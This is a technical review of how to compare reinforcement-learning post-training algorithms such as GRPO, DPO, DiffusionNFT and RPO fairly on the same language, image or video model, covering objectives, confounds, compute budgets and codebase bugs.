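# Reproducible and controlled comparison of reinforcement-learning algorithms on the same generative model

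## The algorithms, the models and the reproducibility problem

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or video. Developers usually build one in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate a very large dataset. Developers then train it further to increase a score called the reward, which measures something they care about, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct or whether an image contains the four giraffes requested in the prompt. The reward comes from an automatic check or from another model trained to predict human judgements. Most algorithms for this second stage use reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system produces outputs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well.

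Researchers have published many of these algorithms, and a typical paper introduces one and reports that it beats an older one. Choosing an algorithm to improve a particular model requires a comparison in which only the algorithm varies, with every run starting from the same checkpoint (the base model) and training on the same reward. Such a comparison is hard to arrange, partly because, according to *Flow-Factory* (Ping, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which presents a shared codebase for image and video models, existing code often ties each algorithm to one model.

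### How the models produce an output

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position the network gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $c$ is therefore a product:

$$\pi(y \mid c) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid c, y_{<t})$$

Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the software adds the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves. One pass through the network gives the exact probability of any finished answer, which nearly every algorithm below needs.

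Diffusion and flow-matching models make an image by removing noise in steps. In flow matching, developers mix a clean image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ as $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$, where $t=0$ is the clean image and $t=1$ is pure noise. They train a network $v_\theta(x_t, t)$ to predict $\epsilon - x_0$, the direction from image to noise, by minimising the squared error. Other diffusion models mix in different proportions, but the idea is the same. A procedure called the sampler generates an image by starting from pure noise and following the predicted direction backwards. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), an open image model that appears throughout this literature, takes 40 steps by default.

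The sampler can be deterministic (an ODE sampler) or add a little fresh noise at every step (an SDE sampler). Many users also use classifier-free guidance, which runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. This makes images follow the prompt more closely but doubles the compute per step. Unlike language models, these models can't efficiently compute exact probabilities, so algorithms that need them use an approximation, the likelihood estimator.

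### What the algorithms try to maximise

Most of the algorithms share one objective:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}[R(x)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, which is the generative model being trained, viewed as a rule for choosing outputs. $R(x)$ is the reward for output $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, usually the base model. The KL term is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x))$ over the policy's own outputs. It is zero when the two models have the same output distribution and grows as the policy moves away from the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference.

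The best possible policy has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,\exp(R(x)/\beta)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this for $R(x)$ and substitute it into the objective, which becomes $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi^*)$. A KL term is never negative, so the maximum comes when $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi^*$. The role of $\beta$ is easiest to see with two outputs that are equally probable under the reference, one of which earns one more point of reward. At $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy produces the better one about 2.7 times as often. At $\beta = 0.1$ it does so about 22,000 times as often.

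*Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Choi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proved that three rather different-looking losses share this optimum. Two algorithms with different values of $\beta$ are solving different problems. If they have the same reward, reference and $\beta$, they in principle have the same optimum, and a fair test measures how close each gets to it and what resources it uses.

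Training without the KL penalty can reduce image quality without lowering the benchmark score. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained SD3.5-M with and without the penalty on GenEval, a benchmark in which an object detector checks whether images contain the right objects, colours and positions. Both versions scored 0.95. But on DeQA, a model that rates image quality, the version with the penalty scored 4.01 and the version without it scored 2.77, compared with 4.07 for the base model. Lambert notes that many developers who train language models to reason now drop the penalty.

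### Policy gradients

The oldest family samples outputs, scores them, and makes the good ones more probable. Its simplest member, REINFORCE, moves the parameters along

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\big[A(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

where the advantage $A(x)$ is the reward minus a baseline, for instance the average reward. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the output leaves the expected direction unchanged and makes the estimate less noisy.

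Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adds two things. Sampling is expensive, so PPO takes several update steps on each batch of rollouts, the outputs sampled during training. It corrects for the policy having moved in the meantime with the ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta(x)/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(x)$, and it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, once an output with a positive advantage has become 20% more probable than it was at sampling time, raising its probability further does not increase the objective. The second addition is a value network, which predicts the eventual reward at every token and serves as the baseline. For a language model, this is another large network to train and hold in memory.

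Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the clipping and drops the value network. It samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt and compares them with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose a language model answers a problem four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, which gives advantages of 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. The update makes the correct answer more probable and the other three less so. If all four answers had been right, or all four wrong, every difference from the mean would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

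The name "GRPO" can refer to different updates in different papers because this formula has several variants. Some statistics software divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when computing the standard deviation. The deviation is then 0.5, and the advantages shrink by about 13%, to 1.5 and −0.5. A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation at all, which leaves advantages of 0.75 and −0.25. Its designers objected that the division gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, though Lambert points out that a lone success on a hard problem may be what the model should learn from. Other methods, including the one in *Advantage Weighted Matching* (Xue, Ge and colleagues, 2025), compute the deviation over the whole batch.

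Liu and colleagues applied GRPO to flow-matching models by treating each denoising step as an action. With an SDE sampler, each step samples from a Gaussian distribution, so the step's probability is easy to compute. The reward comes when the image is finished.

### Preference losses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model and no rollouts. It works from pairs in which people preferred one output, $x_w$, to another, $x_l$. The closed form above, solved for the reward, gives $R(x) = \beta \log(\pi^*(x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)) + \beta \log Z$. In the difference between two rewards for the same prompt the awkward $Z$ cancels. A standard model of choice says that people prefer $x_w$ with probability $\sigma(R(x_w) - R(x_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and so training reduces to a classification loss:

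$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l)}\right)$$

DPO is the usual example of an offline algorithm, one that trains on a dataset collected beforehand, while PPO and GRPO are online and train on fresh rollouts. But DPO can also be run online. Liu and colleagues also tested a version that sampled new image pairs from a copy of the model refreshed every 40 steps, and it did better than offline DPO. So when GRPO beats offline DPO, fresh data may be part of the reason.

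### Weighting the ordinary training loss by reward

Image models allow a third approach, which is to keep the squared-error loss from pretraining, apply it to images the model has generated, and let the reward decide how much each image counts. Advantage weighted matching (AWM), the method of Xue and colleagues, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A(x_0)\,\|v_\theta(x_t,t) - (\epsilon - x_0)\|^2\big]$$

A positive advantage trains the network to reproduce the image, and a negative one trains it to avoid doing so. The distinction from the first family is not sharp here. Xue and colleagues call AWM a policy-gradient method and show that the step-by-step approach follows the same direction as AWM on average, apart from errors due to finite steps, but with a noisier estimate.

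DiffusionNFT, from Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, converts the reward into a number $r$ between 0 and 1 and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\|v^+ - v\|^2 + (1-r)\,\|v^- - v\|^2\big]$$

where $v = \epsilon - x_0$ is the usual target. The network $v^+ = (1-\beta)v_{\mathrm{old}} + \beta v_\theta$ blends the model that generated the images with the one in training, and $v^- = (1+\beta)v_{\mathrm{old}} - \beta v_\theta$ moves the same distance the other way. Fitting $v^-$ to bad images therefore drives $v_\theta$ away from them. The $\beta$ in these formulas has nothing to do with the KL penalty; it controls the size of the step. Anyone copying "β = 1" from one paper's settings into another's code should check which β it is.

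These three families are not the only ones. The online overview *Preference Alignment of Diffusion and Flow-Matching Models* lists seven approaches for image models, including methods that differentiate directly through the reward and others that steer the sampler without training.

### What "reproducible" can mean

People use "reproducibility" to mean at least three things. The weakest is that someone can rerun the same code on the same data and get the same result. Even this isn't automatic, because training uses random numbers throughout and a different seed gives a different model.

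In a stronger sense, a result is reproducible if someone else can write new code from the published description and get the same result. Ping and colleagues did this for Flow-GRPO, DiffusionNFT and AWM on the image model FLUX.1-dev and report reward curves comparable to those of the original implementations. However, Xue and colleagues report a GenEval score of 0.985 for AWM on SD3.5-M, while the comparison by Choi and colleagues gives AWM 0.89 on the same model. Differences in code, settings or length of training could each explain the gap, and the cause cannot be determined from the two scores alone.

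In the third sense, a ranking is reproducible if algorithm A, which beat algorithm B on one model with one reward, also beats it on another. People choosing an algorithm need this kind of reproducibility, and the other two kinds do not guarantee it, because a result can repeat perfectly in anyone's code and still hold for only one model.

Two studies from 2018 demonstrated these problems in the two fields this one grew out of, reinforcement learning and generative modelling. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson and colleagues studied algorithms that learn to control simulated robots. They ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed so much that they looked like results from two different algorithms. They also found that public implementations of the same algorithm could perform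 very differently. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic and colleagues studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators trained against a second network that learns to detect generated images. Researchers had by then proposed many variants intended to improve on the original GAN. With enough tuning and restarts, most reached similar scores and none consistently beat a version from the original 2014 paper, so reported improvements could have come from a larger tuning budget.

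Reinforcement learning on generative models has both ancestors, and there is no obvious reason for it to have escaped either problem.

### Two papers and one image model

Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT, for example, both improve SD3.5-M and report GenEval scores, and DiffusionNFT presents its method as a direct improvement on Flow-GRPO.

| | Liu and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler for rollouts | SDE, 10 steps | ODE, 10 steps (40 for the main model) |
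| Guidance | on, according to the later paper | off |
| GenEval before training | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Rewards per trained model | one | one in the direct comparison, five for the main model |
| GenEval after training | 0.95 | 0.98 with one reward, 0.94 with five |
| Repeated training runs | none mentioned | none mentioned |

In the third row, the weights are the same, but the starting scores differ by a factor of more than two because one group measured the model with guidance and the other without. Guidance accounts for most of the difference between the gain from 0.24 to 0.98 and the gain from 0.63 to 0.95. Flow-GRPO does not list a guidance scale among its settings, so readers have to infer that it used guidance from the later DiffusionNFT paper, which measures 0.63 for the base model with guidance on. The training code also differs, because Flow-GRPO stores the whole chain of denoising steps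 and DiffusionNFT stores only the finished images.

Zheng and colleagues took care to match the earlier work's group size, learning rate and image resolution, and in an appendix they retrained Flow-GRPO without guidance. It reached 0.97, which reduced their method's lead in final score from 0.03 to 0.01. The remaining advantage is mainly speed, with about 1,000 iterations against 4,000. But the two methods still used different samplers, so the loss may not explain all of the speedup.

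How much faster DiffusionNFT is than Flow-GRPO is also unsettled. Zheng and colleagues found it 3 to 25 times as fast in elapsed time across four tasks. Choi and colleagues timed how long each method took to reach 0.95 on GenEval and found their own method 4.6 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO and twice as efficient as DiffusionNFT, which would make DiffusionNFT only about 2.3 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO. Neither of the original papers mentions training the same model twice with different seeds, so we cannot tell whether the remaining 0.01 difference in final score is larger than the random variation between runs.

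## Deciding what to hold fixed

When Zheng and colleagues tested DiffusionNFT against Flow-GRPO, each method kept its own sampler. Different samplers are acceptable when the goal is to choose between two complete methods, because the freedom to use a deterministic sampler is part of what DiffusionNFT offers. But a test of whether DiffusionNFT has the better loss needs the same sampler for both.

### Three different questions

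A researcher who writes that algorithm A beats algorithm B under identical conditions may mean any of three things, and each needs different controls.

| Question | Same for both | Free to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Loss comparison: does this loss beat that one, all else equal? | Checkpoint, trainable weights, prompts, reward, KL strength, sampling procedure, number of rollouts and updates | The loss |
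| Recipe comparison: does this complete recipe beat that one? | Checkpoint, prompts, reward, total compute | Everything the recipe specifies, such as sampler, batch size, prompt filtering and numerical precision |
| Tuned comparison: which algorithm gets the best result with good settings for each? | Checkpoint, prompts, reward, compute per run, tuning budget | The loss and its hyperparameters |

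Comparing the same two algorithms can give a different result in each row. Even a comparison that changes only the loss requires choosing the settings that the runs share. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems and swapped only the loss. They started from a setup close to GRPO, with the clipped loss of a variant called DAPO, and then tried CISPO, which caps the probability ratio but, unlike clipping, lets every token keep contributing to the update. CISPO substantially raised the pass rate at which training leveled off.

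Later they combined CISPO with seven other changes in a full recipe, ScaleRL. Switching ScaleRL back to the DAPO loss left the final pass rate about the same and only slowed training somewhat. Both experiments are proper loss comparisons on one model. Their results plausibly differ because ScaleRL had already fixed some of what was hurting DAPO. It computes the network's final layer in higher precision, which Khatri and colleagues report helps GRPO- and DAPO-style losses a lot by reducing numerical instability.

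The ScaleRL paper also compared ScaleRL with the published recipes of DeepSeek, Qwen, Magistral and MiniMax, and ScaleRL reached the highest pass rate. That result is useful to someone about to train a model, but it doesn't show which of ScaleRL's components was responsible. Finding that out required removing the components one at a time, at 16,000 GPU-hours per run.

### The checkpoint, the prompts and the reward

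All three questions need a common checkpoint, but some checkpoints make the test uninformative. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained several open language models to produce one line from a film, rewarding only the exact line. Qwen2-7B produced it 3.5% of the time before training and 99.9% of the time afterwards. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.48% to 10%. Qwen3-8B, which is larger than either, never produced the line in 10,000 samples before training or in 10,000 afterwards. When the researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the line, raising its starting rate to 42.8%, reinforcement learning took it to 100%.

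A little arithmetic shows why the starting probability matters so much. GRPO learns from a group of answers only if some earn the reward and others don't. If each answer succeeds with probability $p$, a group of eight is informative with probability

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

At $p = 3.5\%$ that is about a quarter of groups, at 0.48% it is about 4%, and at zero it is none. The share falls again at high $p$, to about 8% at $p = 99\%$. Clay and colleagues didn't compare algorithms, but in such a comparison two algorithms will tie if the checkpoint never earns the reward or almost always does.

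How finely the reward distinguishes between answers also matters. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single competition problem that it initially solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the right final answer raised this to 10.2%, while having another language model give partial credit for reaching any of five intermediate results raised it to 92.2%. This was one problem with hand-picked intermediate results, so the effect may not be as large on other problems. Still, an algorithm that receives partial credit has a very different task from one that doesn't, even if both papers describe the reward as "correctness".

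The prompts can even determine whether a useless reward appears to work. Clay and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that random rewards improve some Qwen models at mathematics, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 100 mathematics prompts. When they trained on 10,000 general chat prompts instead, the gain on one mathematics test nearly disappeared, and the score on another fell. OLMo 3, an open model without Qwen's strong prior for mathematics, dropped from 86% to about 32% on grade-school problems after random-reward training on 100 mathematics prompts. Their explanation is that a random reward on a few prompts strengthens the answers the model already tends to give, which helps if those answers are mostly right. The mathematics and chat sets differed in both size and subject, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

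For image models, too, how far one algorithm leads another can depend on the reward. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) compares a new method with Flow-GRPO on PickScore, a model of human preferences, and on a reward obtained by asking a vision-language model whether the image matches its caption. The new method's lead was much wider on the second reward, which was harder to optimise.

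### Which weights may change, and how far

Many projects save memory with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-64 adapter trains about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA restricts the changes training can make and often needs a different learning rate. Comparing one algorithm trained with LoRA to another trained with full fine-tuning therefore mixes the effect of the algorithm with the effect of LoRA. If both algorithms use LoRA, it is unclear whether their ranking would hold under full fine-tuning.

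The KL penalty also limits how far the policy moves, and there are two reasonable ways to equalise it. One is to give both algorithms the same coefficient $\beta$, which in principle gives them the same optimum. But nobody trains to the optimum, and after the same number of steps a faster learner will have drifted further. The other is to compare the algorithms at the same measured drift. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) did this with small language models by plotting quality against KL divergence from the starting model. Quality rose and then fell as divergence grew, so a comparison at a single checkpoint could have caught one algorithm before its peak and the other after it.

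*Finite Difference Flow Optimization* instead chooses checkpoints with roughly the same reward and compares their images. At matched reward, the Flow-GRPO images had drifted in style. With a combined reward, Flow-GRPO could not reach the new method's highest scores, so there were no checkpoints to compare at those scores.

Leaving the KL penalty out of only one algorithm is risky even when the usual quality scores look fine. Liu and colleagues trained an image model on PickScore with and without the penalty. The version without it scored slightly higher on PickScore (23.41 against 23.31), and image quality was nearly the same. But its images had converged on one style, and different random seeds gave almost identical pictures. Without a measure of diversity, dropping the penalty would have looked like a slight improvement.

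### Online and offline algorithms cannot share their data

Algorithms cannot all train on the same data once one of them is online. Two online algorithms with different losses make different first updates, so their rollouts differ from the second batch onward. They can still share the prompts, the sampling procedure and the number of rollouts.

Tang and colleagues recorded everything an online run generated, then trained offline on that data. They used IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared-error loss, because the same formula works online and offline. An offline run that used the recorded batches in their original order would make exactly the same updates as the online run, so they shuffled the batches. The shuffled dataset had the same prompts, outputs and preference labels, but the offline run was still clearly worse than the online one on three of four tasks. On the fourth it came close.

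So the order matters. In the online run, each batch contains the policy's current mistakes, while in the shuffled run, a batch may contain mistakes the policy has already corrected or hasn't yet started to make. Even when the researchers built an offline dataset entirely from the outputs of the final, well-trained online policies, the offline algorithm improved only slightly on its starting model. They had also tried several settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs, so poor tuning is a less likely explanation for the weaker offline results.

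The usual compromise is to sample outputs from the base model, score them with the online algorithm's reward, and turn them into preference pairs. This at least removes differences in where the answers come from and how they are scored. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then varies how often the model that generates the answers receives the latest weights, from never (offline DPO) to every step (online DPO). Separate runs use mathematics problems scored by an automatic check and ordinary chat requests scored by a reward model. The last two columns below are chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4 models.

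| Training | Math500 accuracy (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

In these experiments, most of GRPO's apparent advantage over DPO came from its fresh training data. GRPO scored 4.4 points higher than offline DPO on Math500, and someone who compared only those two might credit GRPO's loss. When DPO also trained on fresh data (online DPO), it scored 0.6 points higher than GRPO, a difference well within the uncertainty. Online DPO scored higher on one of the two chat benchmarks and GRPO on the other.

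The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because GRPO trains on every answer in the group, while DPO trains on only one good and one bad answer. Lanchantin and colleagues tested whether this matters by training DPO on all the good-bad pairs in each group for the mathematics task, and found no substantial difference.

Results from image models are less clear. Flow-GRPO still beat Liu and colleagues' online version of DPO by a large margin. Refreshing every 40 steps may be too infrequent for an image model, although Lanchantin and colleagues found that every 100 steps was enough for mathematics. Flow-matching DPO also depends on a likelihood estimator, which may make it perform worse.

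The problem doesn't arise when every algorithm in the comparison is offline. *FlowCPO* (2026) compares three preference and filtering methods for SD3.5-M in the same offline setting. This tests the losses cleanly, but it can't show how they would perform with fresh data.

### GRPO against fine-tuning on correct answers

A simpler alternative to GRPO is rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), in which the model answers each prompt many times and trains by ordinary imitation on the answers that a checker marked correct. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, asked whether GRPO's advantage over RFT would disappear if both used the same prompts and checker. There was good reason to suspect it would, because GRPO learns nothing from prompts that the model always or never solves. In effect, it selects prompts of medium difficulty, and that selection may be most of what it contributes.

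Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base with LoRA on synthetic counting problems, such as filtering a range of integers and summing what remains. The three prompt sets were 100 easy prompts, 100 of mixed difficulty, and a "curated" set of the 73 mixed prompts that the base model solved sometimes but not always. GRPO ran for 300 steps and sampled eight answers to each of eight prompts per step, for a total of 19,200 answers. RFT drew 192 answers per prompt from the base model before training, which is also 19,200 for the sets of 100. Each combination ran with three seeds. Before training began, Chaudhry wrote down the main predictions and what would count against them.

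The comparison used 27 runs to search for good RFT settings, but took a single GRPO recipe from an earlier paper. This design is useful when tuning both algorithms would take too much compute. If the algorithm without the search still performs better, poor tuning of the other is unlikely to explain the result. The base model answered 67.3% of the test problems correctly.

| Prompts | RFT accuracy (%) | GRPO accuracy (%) | GRPO's lead (points) | RFT updates | GRPO updates |
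|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 | 6,920 | 300 |
| Mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 | 1,992 | 300 |
| Curated | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 | 1,664 | 300 |

The prediction that curated prompts would recover much of GRPO's lead was wrong. RFT scored 2.7 points lower when trained on them than when trained on the full mixed set. Chaudhry then ran three rounds of RFT on the curated prompts, using answers from the newly trained model in the second and third rounds. This recovered 3.2 points of GRPO's 10.9-point lead, or about 30%. But this run also took more updates than single-round RFT, and re-evaluating a model on another machine could shift its score by up to 2.3 points, so the 30% is a rough figure.

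Several differences could explain the other 70%, and the experiment doesn't separate them. GRPO learned from wrong answers, compared answers within each group, refreshed its data 300 times instead of three, and used a higher learning rate. On the curated prompts, it also had more rollouts, 19,200 against 14,016.

It also doesn't show that GRPO beats filtered fine-tuning in general. Chaudhry's RFT kept every correct answer, so easy prompts dominated its training set: only 595 of the 7,961 answers it kept from the mixed set were to hard prompts. Most of GRPO's gain came on the hard problems. Capping the number of answers kept per prompt might have narrowed the gap. Chaudhry notes that Xiong and colleagues (2025) found a method of this kind competitive with GRPO, but theirs sampled new answers at every iteration and had about 860,000 problems available.

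Chaudhry also ran GRPO on the mixed prompts with a random reward, and accuracy fell from 67.3% to 47.7%. A random-reward run is a useful control for any comparison of this type, given what Clay and colleagues found with Qwen and random rewards, and it requires only one extra run per setting.

### Four ways to count a budget

In the table above, both algorithms had the same number of rollouts on the easy prompts, but RFT made 23 times as many updates and trained on 47.2 million tokens to GRPO's 12.4 million. On the mixed prompts, RFT trained on fewer tokens than GRPO, 15.9 million to 23.0 million. Equalising one of these quantities would have made another unequal, so a researcher has to decide which one matters.

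Updates are the easiest to count and the least informative, because one update may use ten outputs or a thousand. *ReSC-Flow-GRPO* (2026) partly deals with this by giving all methods the same group size, number of groups and updates per round. It reports that its method reached 0.95 on GenEval after 1,800 steps, while Flow-GRPO reached 0.92 after 4,800. Liu and colleagues' run of Flow-GRPO also reached 0.95, after 5,600 steps according to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The gap between 0.95 and 0.92 therefore reflects training speed and shouldn't go into a table of final scores. The survey warns that published results for this family of methods mix speed with final scores.

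Rollouts are a better unit when sampling takes most of the compute, but some rollouts take more compute than others. Liu and colleagues cut the denoising steps per training image from 40 to 10 and trained more than four times as fast, with no loss in final reward. Language model rollouts vary with the length of the answer, which can change during training. Chaudhry's GRPO models learned to write longer answers, so their later rollouts took more compute than their earlier ones.

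The number of reward calls matters most when the judge is expensive, such as a large model or a person. It can differ from the number of outputs used in training. Online DPO, for example, scores a whole batch of answers to find the one good and one bad answer it trains on.

GPU-hours track the actual cost of training most closely, but they also depend on the software and hardware. In *Routing Policy Optimization for Online Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the open video model Wan2.2 with their own method, RPO, and with two methods that add noise to the sampler, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO. The reward was HPSv3, a model of human preferences, applied to frames of each video. RPO keeps the sampler deterministic and explores by randomly hiding parts of the video from the network's attention at one denoising step. It then compares pairs of videos that started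 from the same noise. After 50 training steps, the methods had used the following amounts of compute.

| | RPO | Flow-GRPO | DanceGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Videos generated | 6,400 | 25,600 | 25,600 |
| GPU-hours | 25.4 | 93.1 | 102.3 |

RPO used the same number of steps as Flow-GRPO, a quarter as many videos and a little over a quarter as many GPU-hours. The GPU-hours somewhat understate RPO's advantage, because it couldn't use the faster generation software that the other two ran on. Better engineering could lower its GPU-hours without changing the algorithm.

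### When the curves cross

The ranking can also change with the size of the budget. Shen and colleagues generated videos from each run's checkpoints with the same software and starting noise, and scored them with HPSv3. The common software was necessary because the runs' own evaluations had scored the same untrained model at 4.71, 4.92 and 5.53.

| Videos generated in training | RPO | Flow-GRPO |
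|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.29 | 5.29 |
| 2,560 | 7.87 | not measured |
| 6,400 | 7.82 | not measured |
| 20,480 | not measured | 6.63 |
| 40,960 | not measured | 8.42 |

With a budget of 6,400 videos, RPO looks clearly better, scoring more than a point higher than Flow-GRPO does with over three times as many. With 40,960 videos, however, Flow-GRPO scores 8.42, higher than RPO ever did. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that RPO needs fewer rollouts to reach a given reward.

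Nobody ran RPO with the larger budget, so it isn't certain that it would lose there. Its score was flat between 2,560 and 6,400 videos, which suggests a plateau, but a different learning rate or batch size might have let it keep improving. If it did stay flat, Flow-GRPO would overtake it somewhere between 20,480 and 40,960 videos. Flow-GRPO took 75.4 GPU-hours to reach its checkpoint at step 40, so at the same rate it would need about 150 to reach step 80, roughly six times as many as the whole RPO run.

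Shen and colleagues cut Flow-GRPO's rollouts to match RPO's, using two videos per prompt instead of eight, and it learned poorly. Its score was up 0.67 at step 15, below its starting level at step 35, and up 1.28 at the end, while RPO's was up almost 3 points at step 15. Matching rollouts is a fair way to compare the losses, but it removes the larger groups that Flow-GRPO may depend on. The two methods were also not equally tuned, since the researchers chose RPO's settings from a sweep and ran each baseline once.

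The choice of score also matters. Flow-GRPO's extra reward brought no visible advantage on VBench, a benchmark covering 16 aspects of video quality. Flow-GRPO scored 82.02 after 40,960 videos, and RPO scored 82.00 after 6,400. A second RPO training run scored 82.24.

### Fitting the whole curve

Khatri and colleagues wanted to predict crossings without paying for every run to finish. They described the pass rate $R$ after compute $C$ with an S-shaped curve:

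$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the pass rate before training and $A$ is the ceiling it approaches. $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. An algorithm can therefore be better because it has a higher ceiling or because it approaches the same ceiling with less compute.

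An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose two algorithms start at 0.20 and both have $B = 2$. The quick one has a ceiling of 0.52 and makes half its gain by 1,000 GPU-hours. The slow one has a ceiling of 0.61 but takes 3,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain. At 4,000 GPU-hours the quick algorithm leads by 0.50 to 0.46. The curves cross at about 5,200, and at 16,000 the slow one leads by 0.60 to 0.52. Anyone who stopped the comparison at 4,000 would choose the wrong algorithm for a large run.

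Khatri and colleagues saw this pattern. Smaller batches looked better early on but then fell behind, while allowing longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. In their largest experiment, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000. The measured pass rates followed the prediction closely. They repeated ScaleRL three times and found that the estimated ceiling varied by about ±0.02, so a smaller difference between two algorithms' ceilings is weak evidence that one is better.

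The method's fits excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run because early points made them unstable, so many academic budgets would run out before a run produced usable data. Some recipes became unstable in longer runs, and extrapolating from the stable part of such a run would not predict the failure. The formula also assumes that performance never declines, which is more reasonable for pass rates on held-out mathematics problems than for learned rewards. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, quality rose and then fell, and in the video experiments, Flow-GRPO lost about 3 points in its first ten steps before recovering.

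Fitting a curve also requires many measurements. Khatri and colleagues scored the model every 100 steps on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 answers per problem. Shen and colleagues' Flow-GRPO run saved checkpoints only at steps 40, 80 and 120. A curve with three unknowns can usually pass through three points even if it is the wrong curve.

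## Putting every algorithm into one codebase

Two algorithms that share a checkpoint, a reward and a budget but run from separate repositories can still differ in how their code samples outputs, averages the loss and rounds numbers. Any of these differences could explain a difference in score.

### Why separate repositories are a problem

Researchers usually release their code with support for the models in their paper, and support for other models is added later, one at a time. According to its changelog, the Flow-GRPO repository from Liu and colleagues added Qwen-Image and the video model Wan2.1 in August 2025. An outside contributor supplied the Wan2.1 support, which has its own training script. A training loop depends on how a model encodes prompts, what its network takes as input and how its sampler moves from one step to the next. When these details are inside the algorithm's code,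 moving the algorithm to another model means rewriting it, so running N algorithms on M models requires M × N versions.

Few people put every algorithm into one codebase, so comparisons often mix code from several places. *Beyond Normalization* (2026), a paper on scheduling training problems by difficulty, took GRPO and one other baseline from a shared library, ran two more from their authors' repositories with default hyperparameters, and reimplemented a fifth. Using the original code avoids reimplementation mistakes, but it brings in defaults that its authors may have chosen for a different model.

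A bug in one library can also look like a scientific result. Several papers had reported that language models learn to reason better when a single training stage mixes demonstrations with the model's own rollouts than when supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is followed by reinforcement learning. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) traced the reported gains to faulty baselines. To save memory, training code often splits a batch into small pieces and adds up their gradients before each update. The training library DeepSpeed silently dropped some of the pieces when one memory-saving option was on. This bug affected TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, which all rely on DeepSpeed. OpenRLHF also weighted the pieces wrongly. With both bugs fixed, the standard two-stage method beat all five mixed methods on problems like those in training.

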